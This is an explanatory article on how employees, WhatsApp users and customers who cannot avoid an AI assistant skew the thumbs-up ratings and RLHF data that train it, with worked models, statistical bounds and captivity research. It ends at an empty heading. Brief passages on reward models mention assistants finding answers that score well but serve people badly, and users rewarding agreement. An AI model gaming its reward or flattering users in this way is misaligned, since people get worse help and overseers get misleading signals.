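# How captive users distort the feedback that trains AI assistants

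## What is a captive user, and how does user feedback train an assistant?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build them train them partly on users' reactions. Suppose an employee has to use an assistant for part of her work, and a man chose the same assistant for use at home. Both get a poor answer and press the thumbs-down button, and their clicks look identical in the log. If the poor answers continue, the man will probably try a rival product, but the employee will have to keep using the assistant. She may also have clicked because the requirement irritates her, or have held back on other days because she suspects that her manager can see the clicks.

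A developer might not train on clicks from company accounts. If it does, or if it trains on clicks from people required to use an assistant in some other setting, it has to decide how to interpret those clicks.

A captive user is a person who cannot avoid an assistant without serious consequences, such as a penalty at work or the loss of a service they need. A willing user uses an assistant by choice and could stop with little consequence. The term "captive" comes from economics and regulation, where a captive customer is a buyer who has no practical way to change supplier. A mine at the end of a railway branch line was a classic case, because the railway could charge what it chose.

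### Degrees and sources of captivity

Captivity is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much a person would lose by refusing to use the assistant. An employee who would lose her job is more captive than one who would get a disapproving remark. The same person may also be captive for one task and free to refuse the assistant for another. Captive users may still like the assistant, and many people would choose the tool their employer requires even if they had a choice.

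The clearest cases of captive users come from employers. The Washington Post reported in November 2026, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), that some workplaces require employees to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms or to use a set number of tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure AI use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large medical-device company in China that told roughly 5,000 employees in 2025 to submit at least 200 queries a month to its internal assistant. Employees who failed to do so once received a formal warning, and those who failed repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Some employees could presumably have afforded to pay the fine and ignore the assistant, so captivity is a matter of degree even under a written mandate with penalties.

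Users are less captive when a company builds an assistant into an app they already need. BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* describes how Meta AI appears in WhatsApp as a permanent blue circle on the chat screen and an invitation in the search bar. WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", which is true in the sense that nobody has to tap the circle. But users cannot remove it, and leaving WhatsApp to avoid it means giving up their conversations there. They are therefore captive to the assistant's presence more than to its use. For some months, the app also had no other general-purpose assistant. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, a news-agency dispatch of June 2026, Meta barred rivals from WhatsApp's business interface in October 2025 and readmitted them for a fee the following March, after which the European Commission ordered it to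 restore free access.

A customer who wants a refund and meets a chatbot is less free to leave, because they have to get past the chatbot to get the refund. How much less free depends on how hard it is to reach a person. Caswell (2026), in *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots*, tried popular tricks at Amazon, Walmart, AT&T and other companies, and some of them worked, so patient customers could find a way to avoid the chatbot. California has passed a law to make reaching a person faster. From 1 January 2027, companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must connect a customer who asks for a human within 15 minutes, or schedule the conversation within one business day, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes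 a somewhat weaker duty to try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call back. Under either version, a customer who wants to avoid the chatbot still has to wait.

Customer service is another documented way for captive users to supply training data. Meta lets businesses answer their customers with its AI, and tells those customers that it may use their feedback and messages to improve its AI. A person who writes to a shop about a missing parcel can therefore contribute to the development of Meta's assistant without ever having chosen to use it.

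Schools and public services can be harder to leave than most shops. If a school sets homework inside a tutoring assistant, or a benefits office takes applications only through a chatbot, the pupil or claimant has no other school or office to turn to. People who chose an assistant freely can also become captive if switching becomes too hard. Someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about their work and family would have to start again with a rival. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) raised this concern when it opened an investigation into Meta AI in WhatsApp, saying users might become "locked in" because the answers seem to grow more useful as the service gathers information about them. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the authority closed the case in June 2026 without deciding the point, because the European Commission had extended its own proceedings to Italy.

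### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when a product or an organisation gets worse in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), which applies his ideas to online communities, quotes his description of voice, in which customers or members "express their dissatisfaction directly to management or to some other authority". Exit costs a business revenue, so it gets attention even when nobody explains it, but a manager who sees customer numbers fall can tell only that something is wrong, not what it is. A complaint usually comes with a reason, but complaining takes effort, and few people will bother if they expect nobody to listen.

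If customers cannot leave, quality can fall while revenue and user numbers stay level, so a manager who watches those numbers cannot distinguish a service people like from one they put up with. The provider has to rely on what customers tell it, but it has less reason to act on their complaints because they cannot leave if it ignores them.

Hirschman argued that captivity can sometimes help a service improve. In his example, when a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement. A tighter monopoly might do better because it would keep its critics. He used the name "lazy monopolist" for a provider that thrives because its most demanding and well-to-do customers have some limited means of escape. An assistant at work could arguably end up in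 that position if the most skilled employees quietly turned to a rival product on their own accounts and everyone else stayed. The same reasoning counts against discarding captive users' feedback, which may be the fuller record of what is wrong. Willing users who are badly served tend to disappear from the data, whereas captive users remain and can keep pressing thumbs-down.

It is also unclear how much exit accomplishes in practice. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, examined 316 Reddit communities that had gone through conflicts involving their moderators. They measured voice by the number of negative posts about moderators per day, and exit by the share of regular posters who fell silent for at least three weeks. Communities were more likely to change their rules or moderators in periods with more voice. Exit was only slightly associated with these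 changes, and the direction of the association reversed under some definitions of exit. However, Reddit's moderators are volunteers who lose no income when members leave, so a company that sells subscriptions probably watches departures more closely. Members of these communities could also leave freely, so the study helps show how useful exit is as a signal, but not how people behave when they can't leave.

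A thumbs-down is a weak form of voice, since it gives no reason unless the user adds a comment. Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which expresses a feeling and tries to persuade, from effective voice, which has a binding effect through a transparent process. The button fits neither description well. A user who presses it has no assurance that anyone will respond and can't see what happens next, yet the click may change the assistant even if no manager reads it.

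### From reactions to a trained assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. They then train it on example conversations so that it responds like an assistant. The model can now write several fluent answers to the same question, some much better than others. Nobody has written a formula for "better" that covers every kind of question, so developers collect human judgements and train a second model to imitate them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

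In the usual method of training on user feedback, the assistant produces two answers to one request, such as help with a letter to a landlord, and a person picks the answer they prefer. The developer collects many of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they didn't.

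In the next stage, optimisation, the assistant writes answers to many new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the assistant tends to find answers that score well but serve people badly. People don't read most of the answers at this stage. If the reward model has learned a peculiarity of the people who supplied the judgements, the optimisation will apply it to requests those people never saw.

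Developers then often repeat the cycle. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that judgements are most useful when they concern answers from the current family of models, and mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the human judgements.

Much of this data comes from paid annotators rather than users. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. These annotators follow long instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases, and they deliver their judgements in batches under a contract. They judge what the project assigns them, whether or not they feel strongly about it. Users receive no instructions, and they react when they feel like it, to answers they wanted for their own purposes. This gives them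 an advantage, since the person who sent the letter to the landlord knows whether it worked. But Lambert also relays a question from the AI researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote a request should judge the answers, given that people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them.

Annotators are also under an obligation, but it is to rate responses. They do not depend on the assistant to get some other job done, so they are not captive users.

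Companies do not always train on user feedback. According to Lambert, it depends on the application, and some use the feedback only to compare models. His example of a company that does train on it is the image generator Midjourney, which shows several pictures for each request and fine-tunes its models on the ones users select.

User feedback comes in two broad forms. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as copying an answer, continuing a conversation or coming back the next day. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, because every session produces some, but the developer has to guess what it means. A long conversation may reflect interest, or the user may be making a fifth attempt to get a usable answer. Retention, the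 share of users still active after a set time, is a common summary of such behaviour. Captivity affects retention because an employee who is required to use the assistant will return anyway.

Among explicit signals, a choice between two answers may be less affected by a captive user's resentment than a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a pairwise choice, the same person, in the same mood, compares two answers to the same request. An employee who resents having to use the assistant can still tell which answer is better, because her resentment applies equally to both. She may also click at random to dismiss the box, which adds noise. Lambert points out that the choice is only relative, so the preferred answer may be the less incorrect of two wrong ones. A single thumb involves no such comparison, so it reflects the quality of the answer together with the user's expectations and mood, and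 possibly their opinion of being made to use the assistant. Developers can still train on single thumbs, and Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm designed for signals that point in only one direction.

### Selection and coercion

Captivity can alter this feedback in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, it prevents much of the exit selection that occurs among willing users, where dissatisfied people stop using the product and so stop giving feedback. Second, it may change response selection, which is the difference between the remaining users who rate answers and those who don't. Most answers receive no rating, and if people are more likely to rate an answer when they are delighted or annoyed, the ratings will misrepresent the opinions of the majority who don't respond. Captive and willing users may rate answers at different rates.

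The other route is the coercion effect, in which being required to use the assistant changes a person's ratings or behaviour. The group has the same members, but they act differently. If the man at home took a job at a company that required the assistant, and began to rate the same answers more harshly, that change would be a coercion effect.

The medical-device company is an example of how a mandate could change both who rates an assistant and how they rate it. Before the mandate, only 14.8% of employees had ever submitted a query, so any ratings from that period would have come from this small group of volunteers. Ratings from the following months would have included many colleagues who had shown no interest in the tool, which is a selection effect. The volunteers would also have been working under a quota, which might have changed how they rated. A simple comparison of average ratings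 before and after the mandate would have mixed the two effects. Gong and colleagues analysed queries and sales, not ratings, so their figures cannot be used to estimate the size of either effect.

If a dataset contains too few people from some group, a statistician can in principle give those people more weight. But reweighting does not correct a thumbs-up that an employee pressed to please a manager, because the recorded judgement is itself wrong.

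Coercion could make users' ratings either harsher or kinder. Research on captive customers has found anger and resignation among people who cannot leave a service, which would suggest harsher ratings. But Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees lie about how much AI has helped them. What people tell a boss may differ from how they rate an assistant, particularly if they believe the ratings are private. If they think their employer is watching, however, the same pressure could well make their ratings too kind.

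## How can the same assistant score differently with captive and willing users?

The simplest score for an assistant is the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up. That share depends on how good the answers are, but also on who is still using the assistant, who rates it, and whether their ratings match their opinions. Requiring people to use the assistant can change the last three factors even if the answers stay the same.

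### Four steps from an opinion to a score

Suppose each user is either satisfied with the assistant, with probability q, or dissatisfied. The developer wants to know q. (Real users like some answers and dislike others, but the same arithmetic works if we count answers instead of users.) A satisfied user keeps using the assistant with probability s₁, and a dissatisfied one with probability s₀. Among those who stay, satisfied users leave a rating with probability r₁ and dissatisfied users with probability r₀. A satisfied rater presses thumbs-up with probability t₁, and a dissatisfied rater presses thumbs-down with probability t₀. If everyone is truthful, t₁ and t₀ are both 1.

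Thumbs-up clicks come from satisfied users who stay, rate and report truthfully, and from dissatisfied users who stay, rate and press the wrong button. The observed share of thumbs-up, U, is the sum of these two groups divided by everyone who rates:

U = (q·s₁·r₁·t₁ + (1 − q)·s₀·r₀·(1 − t₀)) / (q·s₁·r₁ + (1 − q)·s₀·r₀)

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to stay and equally likely to rate, and everyone is truthful, U equals q. Exit selection occurs when dissatisfied users are less likely to stay than satisfied ones (s₀ < s₁), and response selection occurs when the two groups differ in how likely they are to rate (r₁ ≠ r₀).

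The coercion effect can arise in several ways. Fear of a manager may lower r₀, because people with complaints keep quiet, or t₀, because they press thumbs-up instead. Resentment may lower t₁, if satisfied employees press thumbs-down to protest the requirement. The requirement might even lower q, if it makes people dislike answers they would otherwise have liked. In that case, satisfaction itself would have fallen, and a lower score would be accurate.

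When all ratings are truthful, the formula has a simpler form:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q/(1 − q) × s₁/s₀ × r₁/r₀

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, multiplied by one factor for how the two groups differ in leaving and another for how they differ in rating. These two distortions can therefore compound or cancel.

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, applied a model of this kind to 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other and 99% of the ratings were positive. In their simpler model, about 82% of buyers were satisfied, 17% mildly dissatisfied and 1% very dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers left a rating 82% of the time and very dissatisfied ones 41% of the time, but mildly dissatisfied buyers did so less than 2% of the time. Together, these figures again give 99%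 positive ratings, even though almost a fifth of buyers were unhappy.

Many observers had suspected that unhappy eBay traders kept quiet for fear of getting a bad rating in return, and the estimates confirmed that giving a bad rating made receiving one more likely. eBay's buyers were not captive, but an employee who thinks her manager reads the ratings she gives has a similar reason to keep quiet.

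### One assistant, four scores

Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant, and 600 are satisfied while 400 are not. Among those still using it, 2% of the satisfied and 6% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that unhappy users rate more often is open to doubt, since the opposite was true on eBay. But in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), who work on language models at Cisco, treat negative feedback as typically 1.5 to 6 times more likely than positive, a range that includes the factor of three used here.

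If these are willing users, many of the dissatisfied ones will leave. Suppose 300 of the 400 do, and all 600 satisfied users stay. The satisfied users give 12 thumbs-up and the remaining 100 dissatisfied users give 6 thumbs-down, so the score is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

Now suppose an employer requires the same 1,000 people to use the same assistant. The 400 dissatisfied users can't leave, and if their rating habits don't change, they give 24 thumbs-down. The score falls to 12 thumbs-up out of 36 ratings, or 33%.

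But their habits may well change. If dissatisfied users are afraid to complain and only 1% of them rate, there are 4 thumbs-down and the score is 75%. If 6% of them still rate but half of those who do press thumbs-up to be safe, the score is 67% again.

| Situation | People still using the assistant | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score | Satisfied among the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
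| Willing users, 300 dissatisfied people leave | 700 | 12 | 6 | 67% | 60% |
| Captive users, same rating habits | 1,000 | 12 | 24 | 33% | 60% |
| Captive users, the dissatisfied fear complaining | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| Captive users, half of the dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up | 1,000 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 60% |

Captivity can lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. Finding out which is most common requires research on people who cannot leave a service. A developer who saw 67% from both the general public and an office required to use the assistant might conclude that the requirement had made no difference, even though it had removed one distortion from the office's score and added another.

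The willing users' 67% is fairly close to the true 60% only by luck, so it isn't a sound baseline for judging the captive users' scores. In the simpler formula, the departure of dissatisfied users multiplies the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down by four, and the difference in rating habits divides it by three, so the two effects nearly cancel. If 200 dissatisfied people had left instead of 300, the score would have been 50%, and if 350 had left, it would have been 80%.

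Exit selection can also make a score move in the wrong direction. Suppose the assistant gets worse, so that only 500 of the 1,000 users are satisfied, and 450 of the 500 dissatisfied users leave. The willing users now give 10 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, and the score rises from 67% to 77%. Captive users with unchanged habits would give 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and their score would fall from 33% to 25%. The captive score badly understates satisfaction in both periods, but it falls when satisfaction falls.

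The true figure also depends on which users the developer wants to serve. After 300 dissatisfied people have left, 600 of the remaining 700 are satisfied, or 86%. A developer who cares only about current users would find the score of 67% too low, while one who wants to serve everybody who tried the assistant would find it too high. Captive users can't leave, so the two groups are the same and the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

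Departures also affect what the developer can learn next. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) is a mathematical study of services that retrain on their current users, while users move towards services that already suit them. For example, if young customers move to a new platform, that platform gets more data about them and serves them better, while the old one may serve them worse and lose more of them. A score from willing users may therefore come from a group that earlier versions of the assistant helped to select.

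### Which kind of missing data is this?

Most users never rate, and whether that matters depends on why their ratings are missing. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) set out the standard classification of such reasons, which comes from the statisticians Little and Rubin, in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Here, X stands for the full set of ratings people would give if everyone rated everything, and R for the record of which ratings exist.

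Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a rating exists doesn't depend on the data, so that P(R | X) = P(R). For example, if every user rated the assistant with probability 3%, whatever they thought of it, the score would match the satisfaction of current users, apart from sampling error.

Data are missing at random if the chance that a user leaves a rating depends only on things the developer has observed: P(R | X) = P(R | X observed). Suppose that people with company accounts rate 1% of the time and people with personal accounts 4% of the time, but that within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. Personal accounts would then count for too much in the overall score. The score within each group would still be right, so the developer could correct the overall score by giving each group its proper weight.

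Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing still depends on the value itself after accounting for the observed data. The 1,000-user example fits this definition because dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and the developer doesn't know the opinions of those who don't rate. Knowing who has a company account would not help, because dissatisfied users rate more often even among people with the same kind of account. Exit creates the same problem, because people leave over opinions they may never have recorded.

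There is direct evidence that people choose what to rate in this way. Marlin and colleagues surveyed 5,400 users of Yahoo's online radio service in 2006, and about 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, treat customer-service ratings as missing not at random for the same reason. Neither paper concerns captive users, but captivity is unlikely to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they rate. Fear of complaining would probably strengthen this effect, since that fear silences only people with complaints.

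A developer can't work out from the ratings alone how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate. Suppose that a developer receives 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down from 1,000 captive users and knows that all the ratings are truthful. There could be 600 satisfied users who rate at 2% and 400 dissatisfied users who rate at 6%. But 200 satisfied users who rate at 6% and 800 dissatisfied users who rate at 3% would produce the same counts. Satisfaction is 60% in the first case and 20% in the second.

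Morandi and Viswanathan state the problem as two equations in three unknowns. The developer knows how many ratings there are and how many are positive, but needs to estimate the share of users who are satisfied, how likely satisfied users are to leave a rating, and how likely dissatisfied users are to leave one. More users would make the two counts more precise but would not add a third equation. Morandi and Viswanathan also assume that feedback is honest, and they do not model users leaving. Accounting for captivity would add at least one more unknown, the share of ratings that are false, and a comparison with willing users would add the opinions of those who left.

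The resulting errors can be large. One simulation used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, 62% of which were counted as good. When dissatisfied users were simulated as up to ten times as likely to respond, only 26% of the ratings were thumbs-up. In a real deployment, the raw feedback suggested 34% quality, while a corrected estimate was 83%. That example is weaker evidence because the 83% is the output of a correction method, reported in an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote.

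Real scores are often much higher than 34%, but they are just as hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that 76% of sampled ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73% in November. The ratings could have been this high because most users were satisfied, because many dissatisfied users had already left, or because the dissatisfied users who stayed seldom gave ratings.

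Dellarocas and Wood could recover the true rates on eBay because both sides of each sale could leave a rating. They proved that the number of sales in which one or both sides stayed silent was enough to do this, provided that traders either reported truthfully or said nothing. An assistant does not rate its users, so developers have ratings from only one side. The assumption about truthful reporting is also harder to accept for captive users. Dellarocas and Wood defended it by arguing that most eBay traders never deal with each other again and so have little to gain from a false rating. An employee keeps working for the same manager, and so may have more to gain from one.

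### How much can a few ratings establish?

We can see how little we learn from the ratings by assuming nothing about the people who didn't rate. Statisticians call the result worst-case bounds. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), earlier researchers had worked out such bounds for particular problems, but the formal theory began with a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

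The calculation divides users into those who rate and those who don't. If ρ is the share who rate, then

q = ρ × (share satisfied among raters) + (1 − ρ) × (share satisfied among the silent)

The developer knows everything on the right except the last term, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible q, and setting it to 1 gives the highest. The gap between them is always 1 − ρ, the share of people who stayed silent.

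Of the 1,000 captive users with unchanged habits, 36 rate the assistant, and 12 of those are satisfied. Satisfaction among all 1,000 would be 1.2% if the 964 silent users were all dissatisfied, and 97.6% if they were all satisfied. For the willing users, counting all 1,000 who tried the assistant, the range is 1.2% to 99.4%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the ratings alone don't show which group is more satisfied. If some ratings are false, the true figure could lie outside these ranges.

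Response rates this low do occur. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 exchanges between software developers and an assistant called Cider Chat, and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only about 200 of them, or 0.6%. At that rate, bounds on the share of satisfactory exchanges would be more than 99 percentage points wide. Star ratings have the same weakness. For a scale from 1 to M, Chen and colleagues give the width of the bounds on the average as (M − 1) times the share of missing ratings. With five stars and a response rate of 3%, the bounds would be 3.88 stars wide, out of a possible 4.

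Collecting more ratings at the same response rate does not help. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, showed this with a national poll taken before the 2024 American presidential election. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. By the usual method, support for Donald Trump among those who named a major candidate was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. That margin would have been the same with an unlimited number of respondents.

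A higher response rate narrows the range of possible approval rates, but slowly. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, an evaluation of chatbots about rheumatic diseases, users rated 2,671 of 6,291 answers (an unusually high 42.5%) and liked 93% of those. The share of all answers that users would have liked could still be anywhere from 39% to 97%, depending on what they thought of the unrated ones.

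It is implausible that all 964 silent users in the example hate the assistant, so a developer could reasonably want to exclude such extreme cases. Dominitz and Manski show how to do this using what an analyst knows about non-respondents. If the developer is confident that between 30% and 70% of the silent users are satisfied, the range for the captive group's satisfaction rate narrows to between 30% and 69%. But that range comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from the 36 ratings.

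A wrong assumption can also produce a narrow range that misses the truth. If a developer assumes that the satisfaction rates of silent users and raters differ by at most 10 points, the range is 24% to 43%. That range excludes the true figure of 60% because the actual gap in the example is 28 points, with 61% of silent users satisfied compared with 33% of raters.

Developers can reply that they rarely need to know the exact level of satisfaction, only whether a new version is better than the last. *Who's in Charge?* takes this position on Claude's ratings, arguing that their level is not comparable with general traffic because raters are self-selected, but that trends within them remain informative. This is reasonable as long as the same kinds of people stay, rate and tell the truth in the same proportions from month to month. A mandate can alter all these proportions at once, and in the example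 it cuts the score from 67% to 33% without any change to the assistant.

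## How do people judge a service they cannot leave?

Requiring people to use an assistant can raise or lower its score, depending on how they respond to being unable to leave. Researchers have mostly studied those responses among customers of railways, post offices and welfare services, and among employees required to use particular software. They have found that some people resent being captive and others accept it, and that many captive customers complain only to their friends.

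### Customers who feel captive

Marketing researchers use the term "service captivity" for the experience of being stuck with a provider. *Service captivity* (Rayburn, Mason and Volkers, 2020) describes it as a lack of choice, voice and power. It arises when a customer believes she needs a service and sees no other way to get it. The paper distinguishes eight types. According to *A Systemic Perspective on Captive Services* (Burgraff, Becker and colleagues, 2025), these include captivity to a monopoly, captivity by law and captivity through social pressure.

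This definition depends on what the customer perceives. Volkers, summarising a later dissertation, writes that customers are captive if they don't see leaving as realistic and acceptable, even if they could physically walk out. Some stay because they expect staff or other customers to disapprove of their leaving. By contrast, a person can be a captive user of an assistant without feeling captive. People who are happy with a service have little reason to look for a way out, so those who feel captive are probably more likely to have been unhappy to begin with, and captivity may not be the reason for any low ratings they give.

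In *Development and Validation of a Service Captivity Scale*, Rayburn, Makarem and colleagues (2024) developed a questionnaire to measure how captive people feel and tested it in six studies. They found that a single score could cover limited choice, voice and power. In everyday services, people who felt more captive thought the service was less fair and of lower quality, and criticised it more to others. In longer and more complex services, they also felt more helpless. But a single score can't show whether being unable to leave matters more than being unable to complain. An employee who has to use an assistant might feel much less captive if their employer acts on complaints than if it ignores them.

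The most detailed estimates come from Furrer, Yu Kerguignas and Landry (2021), in *Customer captivity, negative word of mouth, and well-being*. They mailed a questionnaire to 3,150 people in French-speaking Switzerland, picked at random from the phone book, and received 1,017 usable replies. Of these, 327 were about the railway, 352 about the post office and 338 about mobile phone companies. The railway and post office were near-monopolies, while the phone companies kept customers through long contracts and switching costs. Respondents rated the service, their feelings of captivity and four emotions (anger, annoyance, disappointment and a sense of being held hostage) on nine-point scales.

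People who felt more captive reported stronger negative emotions. For each additional point on the emotion scale, customers rated service quality 0.17 to 0.20 points lower, depending on the service. Their satisfaction was 0.25 to 0.43 points lower and their criticism of the provider to other people was 0.29 to 0.45 points higher, counting both direct effects and indirect effects through the other measures. Customers who thought the prices too high were also more likely to respond to poor quality by criticising the provider.

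The survey collected its data at one point in time, so it can't establish that captivity caused the low ratings. The paper opens with a Facebook post by a traveller who missed her connection because her train was stuck for half an hour. The conductor gave her a voucher for railway restaurants that evening, when they were all closed, and she wrote that it was a shame the railway had no competitor. She was plainly angry and felt captive, but the delay alone could explain a bad rating.

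Most of the Swiss customers were also fairly satisfied. Average satisfaction was 7.2 out of 9 for the railway and 7.1 for the post office, almost the same as the 7.3 for the phone companies, which customers could leave more easily. The services are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that monopolies get much worse ratings because people can't avoid them.

In *The Divergent "Loyalty" Behaviors of a Captive Consumer*, Leisen Pollack (2017) studied customers who kept buying from providers they felt stuck with. These customers tended to stay when dissatisfied and gave the provider a significant share of their spending, but mostly spoke badly of it. We would expect this if captivity only kept unhappy customers from leaving, so it doesn't show that captivity made anyone more critical.

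### Resentment and rationalisation

Two psychological theories predict opposite responses to losing a freedom. According to reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people resent the loss and value the lost freedom more. In one early experiment, participants rated a record as more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, which can lead people to disparage whoever imposed the restriction. Research on rationalisation instead suggests that people come to view a restriction more favourably, because something they approve of is easier to live with.

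Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those told it was likely viewed them less favourably, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects were concentrated among students who drove often.

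To test whether the students had simply inferred that a law certain to pass must be a good one, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban would apply in India. If people were only judging the law's merits, the country shouldn't have mattered. But when the ban was certain, those who expected it in the United States valued phone use at the wheel less than those who read about it in India. When the ban was likely but had a small chance of failing, those who expected it in the United States resisted it and valued phone use more than the India group did.

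If the same pattern holds for assistants, employees would resent a mandate most while they thought management might drop it, and would begin to accept it once it was clearly permanent. It may not hold, because the participants read about laws that had not yet taken effect, whereas employees live with a mandate every day. Laurin and colleagues also suggest that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, however certain those restrictions are. And the experiments measured attitudes to a restriction or to the freedom it removed, which may not predict how employees rate the assistant, since an employee can resent her employer's rule and still give the assistant fair ratings.

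It is also unclear whether people would resent a temporary mandate more or less than a permanent one. Laurin and colleagues group temporary restrictions with uncertain ones, which implies more resentment. But *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, cites Brehm's later argument that people are unlikely to show reactance when they know a loss of freedom is temporary and exceptional. The speed-limit and phone experiments varied only how likely the law was, so they don't show how employees would react to a three-month trial of an assistant. The thermostat study also describes an experiment in which a voice-controlled television made mistakes. People showed less reactance when the television displayed what it had misheard, so an assistant that explains its errors might provoke less resentment.

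Compulsion doesn't always cause measurable resentment. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, a study of an environmental initiative, the average reactance score was 2.13 when the initiative was voluntary, and 2.28 and 2.51 in two mandatory versions. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 110 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. *Reactance revisited*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, found that people who felt more reactance were more inclined towards activism, and that this link was stronger when vaccination was mandatory. A mandate might therefore leave most people fairly calm but prompt the most resentful to act.

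A resentful minority could lower an assistant's score considerably, because so few people leave ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 captive users, 12 people pressed thumbs-up and 24 pressed thumbs-down. If 10 satisfied users who would otherwise have stayed silent pressed thumbs-down to protest the mandate, the score would fall from 33% to 26%.

Rationalisation may be harder to detect because it looks much like satisfaction. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that participants viewed restrictive policies favourably when nobody pointed out the restriction, or when somebody did but the participants were preoccupied. An employee who rates an answer during a busy afternoon might therefore be kinder than one who has just read a reminder that the assistant is compulsory.

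A favourable opinion of a forced service is hard to interpret. Burgraff and colleagues describe Anthony, a recovering alcoholic who entered a clinic against his will, ran away and relapsed immediately. After many years of recovery, he said the clinic had helped by giving him hope. He may be right about his own case, but a systematic review cited in the paper found no significant evidence that compulsory drug treatment improves outcomes, so he may also have rationalised a painful experience. Similarly, an employee who rates a compulsory assistant higher after six months may have learned to use it well, or may have come to accept having to use it.

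### Software that employees have to use

Research on office software comes closer to the situation of an employee who must use an assistant. According to the technology acceptance model, a standard theory in this field, people intend to use a program if they find it useful and easy to use. In *Do I really have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) pointed out that researchers had tested this mainly where people had a choice. Their field study of banking employees who had to use the technology found that these attitudes were related to intentions differently than when use was voluntary.

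Hartwick and Barki (1994), in *Explaining the Role of User Participation in Information System Use*, studied employees who helped develop the systems they would use. Taking part made people consider the system more important and relevant to them, and this sense of involvement was linked to using it. But the role of participation and involvement depended on whether use was mandatory. This suggests that developers can't apply what they learn about attitudes and use among willing users directly to captive ones. A later literature review, *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, similarly warns that use may not reflect how employees really feel about a system.

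Opinions of compulsory software can also get worse. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* found that stockbrokers in Africa developed an increasingly negative view of a system they had to use. This doesn't fit the idea that people gradually accept what they can't change. But the stockbrokers may just have discovered more of the system's faults, and without a similar group who used it by choice, we can't tell whether the mandate contributed.

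None of these studies of office software isolated the coercion effect. To do that, researchers would need to randomly make the same program compulsory for some people and optional for others, then compare everyone's ratings. People in the optional group who stopped using the program would still have to rate it, because otherwise exit selection would distort the comparison.

### Resignation and silence

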